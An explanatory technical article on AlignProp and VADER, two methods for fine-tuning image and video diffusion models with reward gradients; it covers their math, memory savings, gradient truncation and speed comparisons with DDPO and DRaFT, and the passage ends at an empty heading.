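# AlignProp and VADER: Deepak Pathak and colleagues on fine-tuning image and video diffusion models by reward backpropagation

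## What AlignProp and VADER are, and what they build on

AlignProp and VADER are methods for fine-tuning diffusion models, which generate an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Both methods score finished outputs with a second network, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and carry that information back through the generator's steps to adjust its weights. AlignProp does this for images and VADER for video. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues introduced AlignProp in October 2023 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, which they revised in June 2024. VADER followed in July 2024.

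AlignProp is by Mihir Prabhudesai, Anirudh Goyal, Deepak Pathak and Katerina Fragkiadaki, in that order. Goyal was at Google DeepMind and the other three were at Carnegie Mellon University. VADER is by Prabhudesai, Russell Mendonca, Zheyang Qin, Fragkiadaki and Pathak, in that order. In this field, the first author usually does most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, so Pathak has the senior position on VADER and a supporting one on AlignProp. He is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Robotics at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and co-founder and chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, according to the institute's notice by Lindahl (2026).

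### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts with spoiling pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

The notation follows *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* by Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023). The step number $t$ indicates how much noise has been added to the image. At small $t$, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is nearly intact; at the last step $T$, it is almost entirely noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy image $x_t$, the text prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and predicts the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.

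Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats a two-part update, usually 50 times. The first part uses the network's guess to estimate the clean image, and the second puts back a slightly smaller amount of noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

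For example, suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5, the noise is 1, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are 0.6 and 0.8. The noisy pixel is then 1.1. A perfect guess of the noise recovers 0.5 exactly, while a guess of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 0.63. Part of this error carries over to the next, less noisy version of the pixel, but later steps can still correct it. The early steps determine what is in the picture, and the later ones fill in the detail. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that AlignProp fine-tunes, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

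This update rule, called DDIM, adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same noise, prompt and weights always give the same image. The image is therefore a very long but differentiable function of the weights, and reward backpropagation uses its derivative.

The training loss measures how well the network imitates a collection of images, most of them scraped from the web with whatever captions they had, and doesn't account for what a user wants. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) give the example of file size, which people rarely mention in captions, so users can't request a small file through a prompt. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) list everyday failures such as wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that most people dislike. They attribute these to noisy training data that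 differ from the prompts people type.

### What the score is made of

A reward model is a network that takes an output, often with its prompt, and returns one number. Most come from human comparisons. Annotators see several images for the same prompt and rank them, and training then adjusts the network $f$ so that the preferred image $x_i$ scores above the rejected image $x_j$. Xu and colleagues use the standard loss for this:

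$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(c, x_i) - f(c, x_j)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the noise level above, and it maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two images score the same and about 0.13 when the preferred one scores 2 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score from a preference model means little by itself.

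AlignProp and VADER mostly use two reward models. The older is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. LAION is a non-profit that assembles open image datasets, and its predictor is a small linear model on top of CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. Prabhudesai and colleagues, like Black and colleagues before them, report that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings.

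That figure covers only part of the data. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, the founder's own announcement, Schuhmann (2022) attributes the 176,000 ratings to one of three sources, a set of AI-generated pictures rated by volunteers. The other two are a set of logos and about 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and counted 428,632 training images, about 60% of them from the contest. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures, and eighteen people rated the logos. The contest votes measured how well a photograph met a set theme, whereas the predictor is supposed to answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

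To find out whose taste the predictor reflects, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and two reached 7. The median for the European paintings was 5.73. In a second collection, nearly every Paris street scene by Edouard Cortès passed 6.5, but only one of 762 Picassos and no abstract paintings did. The predictor gives higher scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. Prabhudesai and colleagues report average scores near 9 after fine-tuning, far above almost everything in the museum.

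According to Schuhmann, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the LAION images that this same predictor had rated 5 or higher. Fine-tuning for the aesthetic score therefore pushes the model further in a direction that the choice of training data already favored.

The second reward model, HPSv2, does look at the prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built it by fine-tuning CLIP on human choices between images. They report 798,090 choices on 433,760 "pairs of images", and Prabhudesai and colleagues repeat both numbers. The breakdown that Wu and colleagues give shows that the second number counts single images: 107,515 training groups of four, plus 3,700 test images. It also shows that 153,000 of the choices belong to the test set, which leaves 645,090 for the model to learn from. A team of 57 contractors without special training in art did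 the work, and each training group got its ranking from one person. The training pictures came from four generators released in 2022 and from ordinary photographs. A heavily fine-tuned model can easily produce images unlike any of these. (HPSv2 scores that appear as roughly 0.3 in VADER's tables appear as roughly 3 in AlignProp's.)

Xu and colleagues tested how well several such models predict which image a person will prefer, using 6,399 comparisons where guessing would be right half the time. The aesthetic predictor picked the preferred image in 57% of cases, and ImageReward, their own reward model, did so in 65%. Two of their annotators also agreed with each other about 65% of the time. A preference score is therefore about as reliable as one more person's opinion, which is reasonable for ranking generators over thousands of images but rather weak as a target for training a single model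 for hours.

### Two ways to use a score

The simplest way to use a score is to generate many images, keep or upweight the high-scoring ones, and continue ordinary training on those. Black and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning works better. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), is the main baseline in both the AlignProp and VADER papers.

Reinforcement learning needs to know how probable an output was, so that it can make good outputs more probable. For a whole diffusion image that probability is out of reach. Black and colleagues got around this by treating generation as a game of many moves. The state of the game is the current noisy image together with the prompt and the step number, and the move is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. Each move has to contain some randomness, so DDPO uses a sampler in which the network gives only the center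 of a bell curve and the next image is a random draw around it. The probability of a single draw is easy to compute exactly. The reward arrives once, at the end, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The first factor is the direction to move the weights to make this draw more likely. The second is the reward of the finished image, which multiplies every step equally. In practice, Black and colleagues reuse each batch of images for several updates. They correct for how the weights have changed since the images were made, and they limit how far each update can move the weights.

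The reward enters this formula only as a value. It can be the size of a JPEG file, the similarity between the prompt and a caption that another AI model wrote for the picture, or a person's judgment. But the same number applies to all 50 steps and every pixel. If an image scores well because of its sky, the update also reinforces the random choices that made the grass, and only averaging over many images reveals which choices mattered. Statisticians call this high variance, and Prabhudesai and colleagues criticize reinforcement learning for it.

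Reward backpropagation asks more of the reward and gets more from it. The reward has to be differentiable, as a neural network is. *Text2Stereo* (2025), a later project that uses AlignProp to make pairs of images for stereo viewing, compresses the whole denoising process into one function, $x_0 = \pi_\theta(x_T, c)$, and the objective into the average of $R(\pi_\theta(x_T, c))$ over the training prompts. The chain rule does the rest:

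$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{d x_0}{d\theta}$$

For a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, the first factor has 786,432 entries, one for each color value. Each entry gives the direction in which to change that value to raise the score, and how strongly the score would respond. The second factor carries these entries back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights. Clark and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "discards useful information" when such derivatives exist. However, training on the same information also quickly teaches the generator to exploit any flaws in the reward model.

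When a reward isn't differentiable, a differentiable stand-in will often do. JPEG file size has no useful derivative, so Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a CLIP model to predict it and used the prediction as the reward. But the generator is then trained to optimize the stand-in, so any error in the stand-in becomes part of the objective.

### ReFL, DRaFT and the question of who was first

Before AlignProp, Xu and colleagues had already sent a reward's gradient into a diffusion model. Their April 2023 paper, which introduced ImageReward, also described a method called ReFL (reward feedback learning). They had noticed that in a 40-step generation, the score of the image predicted from an intermediate step becomes informative after about step 30. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 without tracking gradients. It then takes one more step with gradients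 tracked, predicts the clean image directly from there and scores it, so the gradient passes through only one denoising step. To keep the model from drifting, Xu and colleagues add the standard noise-prediction loss on ordinary image-text pairs.

In late September 2023, about a week before AlignProp, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). The two methods overlap heavily. Both differentiate through the sampling chain, save memory by training small added matrices and recomputing intermediate values, and optimize for the aesthetic score and HPSv2.

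In the revised text of AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues write that DRaFT does not do full backpropagation. This is wrong, because Clark and colleagues write in their abstract that they backpropagate "through the full sampling procedure", and their basic version runs the gradient through all 50 steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues may have meant the shorter versions that Clark and colleagues went on to recommend, which cover only the last step or the last few. But AlignProp does not always cover the full chain either, since it draws the number of steps at random for each update. AlignProp mainly added that random draw to DRaFT, and VADER added video. In their conclusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues themselves describe AlignProp as extending the work of both earlier teams.

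### What "aligning" means in these papers

In both papers, aligning a model means raising its average on a chosen score, which is less than readers who know the word from debates about AI safety might expect. (A narrower sense, "image-text alignment", means only that the picture matches the prompt.) Prabhudesai and colleagues name "ethical image generation" as one use. In their closest experiment, they prompt the generator for some object "and Books" and reward it when a detector finds no books in the picture. They present this as a simplified version of removing abusive or harmful content. The experiment shows that the procedure can suppress a kind of object that a detector recognizes. It doesn't show whether a detector can recognize harm, which depends on context far more than the presence of a book does, and a better way of computing gradients doesn't solve that problem.

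The procedure also works whether the goal is to raise or lower a score. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train one model to produce images that compress well and another to produce images that compress badly. They also used it to generate adversarial examples, which are images made to fool a classifier.

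## How to fine-tune an image or video model by reward backpropagation

AlignProp starts from a pretrained generator, a differentiable reward and a list of text prompts. It needs no training images because the generator makes new ones in every round. For the aesthetic score, Prabhudesai and colleagues used the names of 50 animals as prompts. For HPSv2, they used about 3,200 prompts in four styles, with 600 per style for training and 200 per style for testing.

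A round begins with fresh noise $x_T$ for each prompt in the batch. The generator turns the noise into an image in 50 DDIM steps, and the reward model scores the result. The loss is the average score with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c \in P} R\big(\pi_\theta(x_T, c)\big)$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta$ is again the whole denoising process written as one function. The chain rule splits the gradient of this loss into one term per step:

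$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t}\cdot\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the effect of the intermediate image $x_t$ on the final score, through all the steps that follow. The second factor is the direct effect of the weights on $x_t$ in the single step that produced it. There are 50 terms because the same network performs every step. The Adam optimizer then updates the weights with a learning rate of 0.001, and the next round generates images with the updated model.

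It isn't clear how much the deterministic sampler matters. When Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced DDIM with a sampler that adds new noise at every step, the average HPSv2 score after 100 epochs was 2.97 instead of 3.30. Clark and colleagues tried the same replacement in DRaFT and found that the two samplers performed similarly. In principle, backpropagation works with either sampler, since the added noise can be treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

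### Fitting 50 steps into memory

Backpropagation uses the intermediate values that the network computed while making the image, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion, one image at a time, involves a single pass through the network and takes about 20 GB. Prabhudesai and colleagues multiply this by the 50 steps in the full chain to get an estimate of about 1 TB, while the A100 GPUs they used have at most 80 GB each. The true figure is probably lower than 1 TB, because part of the 20 GB holds the weights and the optimizer state, which all 50 steps share.

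Their first remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices next to them. A layer that computed $h = Wx$ now computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries. With $A$ of size 4 by 1,000 and $B$ of size 1,000 by 4, only 8,000 entries are trained. The added term starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. In Stable Diffusion, LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000, and Prabhudesai and colleagues give the memory use as about 500 GB. In their tests, training the full network scored 3.09, lower than LoRA's 3.30.

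Gradient checkpointing saves far more memory, bringing the requirement down to 15 GB. Clark and colleagues describe a version that stores only the input to each denoising step. The backward pass then goes through the steps one at a time, rerunning the network on the stored input to recover the intermediate values and discarding them after use. Stable Diffusion's compressed image has only 16,384 numbers, so 50 stored inputs take a few megabytes. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that rerunning the network doubles the processing per training step.

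They also tried EDICT, a sampler whose steps can be reversed exactly, so the computer can reconstruct earlier images from later ones instead of storing them. It took twice as long as checkpointing and scored only 2.95.

### How far back to send the gradient

Memory no longer prevents the gradient from running through all 50 steps, but backpropagating through all of them made the model collapse within two epochs. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore keep only the terms of the sum for the last $K$ steps. The generator still runs all 50 steps, but the gradient calculation treats the image that enters the last $K$ steps as fixed. AlignProp draws a new $K$ for each update, uniformly between 0 and 50.

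After 100 epochs on HPSv2, this random draw gave an average score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed $K$ of 10 and 2.91 for a fixed $K$ of 1. The untuned model had scored 2.74 on the training prompts. To explain why a long gradient should help, Prabhudesai and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and switched off its LoRA weights for ten steps at a time. Doing this in the early steps changed what was in the picture, while doing it in the late steps changed the fine detail. A gradient that covers only the last step contains no direct information about how to improve the early ones.

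Clark and colleagues found the opposite. They compared $K$ of 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 on HPSv2, and smaller values trained faster and reached higher final scores. For the aesthetic score, results got worse as $K$ rose above 10. They also measured the length of the gradient, which grew steeply with $K$.

A toy model shows how this growth comes about. Suppose the image is a single number, and each step multiplies it by $a$ and adds one trainable weight, so that $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + \theta$. A small increase in $\theta$ at the last step passes straight into $x_0$. The same increase one step earlier reaches $x_0$ multiplied by $a$, and two steps earlier by $a^2$. Through the last $K$ steps, the derivative is

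$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{K-1}$$

For $a = 1.1$, this sum is 1 at $K=1$, 15.9 at $K=10$ and about 1,164 at $K=50$. At $K=50$, the earliest step contributes 107 and the last step contributes 1, so the update mostly reflects the early part of the chain. With $a = 0.9$, the sum never exceeds 10 and the early steps contribute little. In a real generator, a large matrix that changes with every step and image replaces $a$, and measurements by Clark and colleagues suggest that it mostly amplifies the gradient.

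This gives a reason to avoid a large fixed $K$, but it doesn't explain why the two teams disagree about $K=1$ and $K=10$. Both used the same reward and nearly the same generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4 for DRaFT, 1.5 for AlignProp). One possible cause is the optimizer settings. Prabhudesai and colleagues give a single learning rate for all their experiments, and a rate that suits random truncation may be too low or too high for $K=1$. Training length may also matter. Most of the models that Clark and colleagues compare had 10,000 updates, and if 100 epochs of AlignProp amounted to far fewer, its $K=1$ model may not have finished learning. But training length can't be the full explanation, because Clark and colleagues also saw faster progress per update with small $K$.

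Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, could also affect the comparison because it stops a few very large gradients from dominating. In the toy model with $a = 1.1$, draws of $K$ above 40 make up a fifth of all updates but supply about 64% of the total gradient. With clipping, large and small draws count about equally. A later version of AlignProp's code clips by default, but Prabhudesai and colleagues don't mention clipping in their paper. In DRaFT, clipping improved the results for large values of $K$, but small values still did better.

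All 50 steps share the same weights, so even with $K=1$, an update computed at the last step also changes the early ones. Clark and colleagues checked this by applying the LoRA weights from a model trained with $K=1$ during only part of the generation. Applying them only at the end lost much of the effect, so the early steps had changed in useful ways even though no gradient had passed through them.

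Neither team ran the other's settings, so the question stays open. Comparing scores wouldn't settle it, because a higher score on the training reward doesn't guarantee a better picture. Prabhudesai and colleagues write that human evaluations favored the uniform draw, but the evaluations they report compare AlignProp with other methods, not different values of $K$. The closest is a comparison with ReFL, which also sends the gradient through one step. People preferred AlignProp's images for quality 71.2% of the time and for their match to the prompt 65.0%. But ReFL also stops generating early, so $K$ isn't the only difference.

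Prabhudesai and colleagues cite Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier's *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) for the random draw. Tallec and Ollivier randomize the cut, and they also scale up the gradient each time it passes a point where the cut could have fallen. This compensates for the times when the cut does fall there, so the result equals the full gradient on average.

AlignProp's formula has no such weights. With $K$ drawn uniformly from 1 to 50, the last step contributes to every update and the first step to only one in fifty. In the toy model, the average derivative is then about 246 instead of 1,164. AlignProp's gradient is thus weighted toward the late steps, though less than with a fixed $K$ of 10. This may well be an advantage, because with the compensating weights the updates would on average follow the full gradient, which made the model collapse.

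When the Carnegie Mellon researchers moved to video, they cut backpropagation from many denoising steps to one. In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, the VADER paper, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) describe the results as "competitive" for much less memory. They give no scores for larger $K$, the number of steps the gradient passes through. For someone starting out, $K=1$ is the sensible first choice because it needs the least memory, and larger values are worth trying if the content of the pictures doesn't change enough.

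Clark and colleagues also make single-step DRaFT more efficient by adding a little noise to the finished image, denoising it again and summing the reward gradients from several such repeats. With two repeats, training was about twice as efficient as plain $K=1$ for roughly 10% more computation.

### Choosing a reward and combining two

For their book-removal experiment, Prabhudesai and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a model that detects objects named in a text query. They set the reward to $1 - c$, where $c$ is the detector's confidence that the picture contains books. A picture with books that the detector fails to recognize therefore gets the same reward as a picture without books.

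Clark and colleagues used the same detector with a slightly different reward, which also counts the area of the detected objects. After fine-tuning against "a person" and "people", the model generated a farmers' market with only vegetables. They then reversed the sign of the reward and got strawberries in pictures of "a bowl of fruit".

AlignProp relies on a trained predictor for JPEG compression. Clark and colleagues instead wrote the compression in differentiable code and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. This reward measures lost detail rather than file size, but it doesn't need a trained predictor, whose errors the generator could exploit. The resulting images had plain backgrounds and smooth, simple objects.

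One way to pursue more than one goal is to add the rewards together during training, which requires choosing a weight for each. Clark and colleagues multiplied HPSv2 by 2, the aesthetic score by 0.05, and PickScore, another model of human preference, by 10. The weights differ so much because the gradients of the three rewards have very different sizes. The researchers chose them by looking at sample images.

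The second way is to train a separate set of LoRA weights for each reward and average them afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

Changing $\alpha$ then requires no new training. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this with $\alpha = 0.5$ on a model trained for aesthetics and one trained for compressibility:

| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score | Average of the two |
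|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for compressibility | 5.32 | 8.32 | 6.82 |
| Half of each | 6.61 | 7.92 | 7.27 |
| Trained for aesthetics | 7.13 | 5.57 | 6.35 |

The two original models' scores average 6.23 and 6.95, and the mixed model beats both averages. This is a good result for such a simple operation, though it covers only one pair of rewards. The last column also gives equal weight to a point of aesthetics and a point of compressibility, which is arbitrary.

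### What changes for video

VADER follows the same procedure, but the memory it needs grows with the number of frames. Its algorithm runs the full denoising chain and blocks the gradient of the network's prediction at every step before the last $K$. It then computes the gradient of the reward and updates the weights. (As printed, the last line of the algorithm subtracts the reward gradient, which would lower the score. The correct sign is plus, and the published algorithm for DRaFT has the same slip.)

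Besides using LoRA, checkpointing and $K=1$ in VADER, Prabhudesai and colleagues save memory by decoding and scoring only a few randomly chosen frames. Like Stable Diffusion, the video models they use work on compressed images, and decoding these into pixels takes a lot of memory. When the reward is an average over frames, a random sample gives the right gradient on average, with some added noise. For their longest videos, they also move the stored values from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower.

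In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient*, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues report that training took 12 hours on average on two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, but the guide to their released code lists four such GPUs. They also report that VideoCrafter2, one of the models, can be fine-tuned on a single 16 GB GPU with one video at a time. Open-Sora 1.2, a larger open model, needs 48 GB for two seconds of 360p video.

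Most of VADER's rewards score one frame at a time, including the aesthetic score, HPSv2, PickScore and the object detector YOLOS, which the researchers used to replace books in videos with things like a blanket or bread. These rewards are easy to find, but they don't measure motion, so a video can get the maximum score even if nothing moves or its frames don't fit together. Prabhudesai and colleagues recognize that fine-tuning could produce such videos but report that it didn't, which they attribute to the video model's original training. That explanation is plausible with $K=1$ and a few hours of fine-tuning, but nothing in the reward prevents such videos.

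A reward computed from the whole video can depend on motion. The researchers used VideoMAE, a network that classifies human actions, and rewarded the probability it gave to the action in the prompt. On the training prompts, the average probability rose from 0.14 to 0.79. For "A person eating donuts", the fine-tuned model made the face clearer and put sprinkles on the donut. VideoMAE had often misclassified the videos made before fine-tuning as baking cookies, and the sprinkles made the donut easier to tell from a cookie. So even with this reward, part of the gain came from a change that would show in a still picture.

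Prabhudesai and colleagues also used a whole-video reward to make longer clips. Stable Video Diffusion turns a still image into a short video. Feeding its last frame back in as a new starting image extends the video, and three rounds make it three times as long. But the model wasn't trained on its own output, so errors build up and objects such as a teddy bear lose their shape. The reward comes from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest. The smaller its prediction error, the higher the reward. A video is easier to predict when the bear keeps its shape, and fine-tuning removed the distortions in the examples the researchers show. Videos with little movement are also easy to predict, so the reward may favor them.

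### Later uses and the available code

Two projects from 2025 used reward gradients where a general preference score would have helped little. One of them, *Text2Stereo*, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce a left and a right view in one image. It then runs AlignProp for 300 iterations, cutting the gradient at a random step. Its main new reward compares a depth estimate from both views with one from the left view alone, which should agree if the views fit together. A second reward, HPSv2, keeps the image close to the prompt, and a third penalizes misplaced depth.

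Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, trained Open-Sora to generate realistic videos of falling objects. They began with ordinary training on simulated videos, then used reward gradients to bring the object's motion and shape closer to those in the correct video. On real footage, ordinary training reduced the average error in the object's path from 0.175 to 0.076, and a reward based on optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel, reduced it further to 0.067. However, the same reward made the object's outline less accurate, and in simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects the overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.129 to 0.071.

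For a while, AlignProp was also available in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. According to the documentation, which credits Prabhudesai and colleagues, that version by default draws $K$ from 0 to 50, clips gradients at a length of 1, and uses a sampler that adds noise at each step, unlike the one in the paper. For smaller GPUs, the documentation recommends switching off the random draw, which sets $K$ to 1.

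Hugging Face removed the AlignProp trainer from TRL in version 0.24.0, along with the trainer for DDPO, according to its *Releases*. The documentation is still online, but the list of current trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL*, updated after the release of version 1 in March 2026, doesn't include AlignProp, and the library now concentrates on language models. Anyone who wants to use AlignProp has to install an older version of TRL or work from the researchers' own code.

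## How much faster it is than reinforcement learning

The main argument for reward backpropagation is that it needs fewer images and less time than a policy gradient to reach the same score. A simplified case shows why. Suppose an image consists of $d$ numbers and its score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = g \cdot x$. The gradient is then the list of weights $g$, and backpropagation returns it exactly from a single image. A policy gradient has to find $g$ by trial and error. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, records the change in the score, which is $g \cdot \epsilon$, and multiplies the noise by that change:

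$$\hat{g} = (g\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = g, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}-g\|^2 = (d+1)\,\|g\|^2$$

The estimate is right on average, but its squared error after one trial is $d+1$ times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging over $N$ trials divides this by $N$, so it takes about $d$ trials to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. Stable Diffusion's compressed image has 16,384 numbers, so this takes more than 16,000 images.

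Measured speed-ups are much smaller. The trainable weights change many pixels together, so there are fewer independent directions to explore than pixels. Training also doesn't need an accurate gradient at every update, because errors partly cancel over many updates. And a real reward isn't a weighted sum, so even an exact gradient predicts the change in reward accurately only for small changes to the image.

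The extra work of backpropagation doesn't cancel the advantage. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass through a network takes as much computation as two forward passes. DDPO generates an image in 50 forward passes and then needs another forward and backward pass for each step, for a total of about 200 forward passes. AlignProp also generates in 50 passes, then reruns and differentiates 25 steps on average, for a total of about 125. With $K=1$ the total is about 53. So if reward backpropagation needs fewer images, it should also need less time.

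### AlignProp against DDPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size, using HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp reached an average score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. AlignProp was therefore about 29 times faster, which they call a 25-fold speed-up. They also report that AlignProp needed 25 times less data.

However, 2.8 is a low threshold. Untuned Stable Diffusion scored 2.74 on the training prompts and 2.86 on the test prompts, so on the test prompts it was above the threshold before any training. On the training prompts, 2.8 is about a tenth of the way to AlignProp's final score:

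| Method | HPSv2, training prompts | HPSv2, new prompts | Aesthetic score, training animals | Aesthetic score, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.74 | 2.86 | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward-weighted training | 2.81 | 2.91 | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 2.87 | 2.93 | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 3.30 | 3.32 | 8.94 | 8.71 |

The low threshold doesn't necessarily exaggerate AlignProp's advantage. A threshold of 3.0 would give no ratio, because DDPO ended at 2.87. The 25-fold figure therefore describes the start of training, and the final scores are better evidence that AlignProp optimizes the reward more effectively. AlignProp also keeps its advantage on animals and prompts that weren't used in training.

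It's unclear how long the models in the table trained. The main text gives 100 epochs, but according to the appendix, the researchers stopped aesthetic training at the seventh because the images would otherwise no longer match their prompts. If only AlignProp stopped at the seventh epoch, the table understates its speed. If it ran for all 100, its score of 8.71 comes from a model trained far past the seventh epoch, where the researchers say they stopped.

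Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images from models trained on HPSv2, collecting 500 responses per question. People preferred AlignProp's image to DDPO's for quality in 82.4% of comparisons and for match to the prompt in 63.6%. Against untuned Stable Diffusion, the figures were 79.2% and 65.6%. These similar margins suggest that DDPO had hardly improved the images, which fits its small gain in HPSv2. The DDPO model was still early in its progress, however, and a longer run might have done better.

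### Why DRaFT reports a factor of 200

Clark and colleagues claim a much larger speed-up for DRaFT, more than 200 times over DDPO on the aesthetic score. Kevin Black reran the DDPO experiment for them because the results he and his colleagues had originally published used a faulty implementation of the reward. The corrected DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. With a 200-fold speed-up, DRaFT would need 250 images to reach the same score, or about 60 updates at its batch size of four. A complete small DRaFT run of 2,000 updates took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU v4 chips.

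The error probably doesn't affect the comparison with AlignProp. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the official DDPO code themselves, and the score they got on the training animals, 7.18, is close to the corrected result.

These comparisons depend heavily on the reward. In AlignProp's experiments, DDPO achieved 45% of AlignProp's gain on the aesthetic score but only 23% on HPSv2. The aesthetic reward ignores the prompt, so one change of style can raise the score for every animal prompt. HPSv2 scores depend on the prompt, and the prompts used to fine-tune on it were far more varied.

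The size of the speedup also depends on whether it is measured in reward queries or GPU time. Black and colleagues count reward queries because scoring is the limiting factor in many practical applications. This makes sense when a person or a very large model does the scoring. HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor take little compute to run, so GPU time is the more useful measure for them.

The differences from other reward-gradient methods are much smaller. Clark and colleagues trained ReFL for 10,000 updates and got an HPSv2 score of 0.343, compared with 0.347 for DRaFT with $K=1$ and 0.354 for a DRaFT variant that averages several noisy repeats. That variant also learned about twice as fast as ReFL. On AlignProp's scale, their ReFL result would be 3.43, higher than AlignProp's own 3.32. The two teams' setups differ, but this makes it doubtful that ReFL is as weak as it looked in AlignProp's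 human study. ReFL may have needed more training.

### The larger gap for video

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with DDPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable and the other less probable. They adapted the image versions of both methods to video and, for DPO, used the reward model to pick the preferred video in each pair.

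| Method | Aesthetic score, new prompts | HPSv2, new prompts | Action recognition, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned video model | 4.49 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DDPO | 4.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| VADER | 7.12 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

The new prompts, such as a bear playing chess, each combine a common animal with one of three activities. VADER also improved a model that animates still pictures. Training the model on photographs of Labradors raised its aesthetic score on photographs of Maltese dogs from 4.96 to 7.64.

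These results don't give a speed ratio, because DDPO and DPO barely learned anything. VADER's scores began to level off within 12 GPU-hours, half of an average training run. DDPO had raised the aesthetic score of images by more than a point, but it gained only 0.03 here. Either policy gradients are much worse suited to video, or the adapted DDPO needed a longer run or different settings.

Prabhudesai and colleagues favor the first explanation and tested it by training VADER and DDPO at increasing video resolutions. After 100 optimization steps, VADER's lead in reward was larger at higher resolutions. The calculation with $d$ numbers predicts this, since a larger video means a larger $d$. But 100 steps is a short run for a policy gradient, so the test can't show what reward DDPO would eventually reach.

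The human study for VADER was smaller, with 100 responses per question, and compared it only with the untuned base model, ModelScope, not with DDPO or DPO. People preferred VADER's video for quality 79% of the time and for its match to the prompt 61% of the time. With 100 independent responses, the margin of error on the second figure is about ten percentage points, so the true preference could be close to even.

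In the same paper, Prabhudesai and colleagues write that methods without reward gradients still dominate for image generation, because training takes less than 24 hours and the efficiency gains from gradients "are not significant". This is consistent with their earlier measurements. Cutting 23 hours to 48 minutes is convenient for someone who fine-tunes a model once but rarely decides which method they use, though it matters more to someone who wants to try dozens of rewards.

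### Rewards without a gradient

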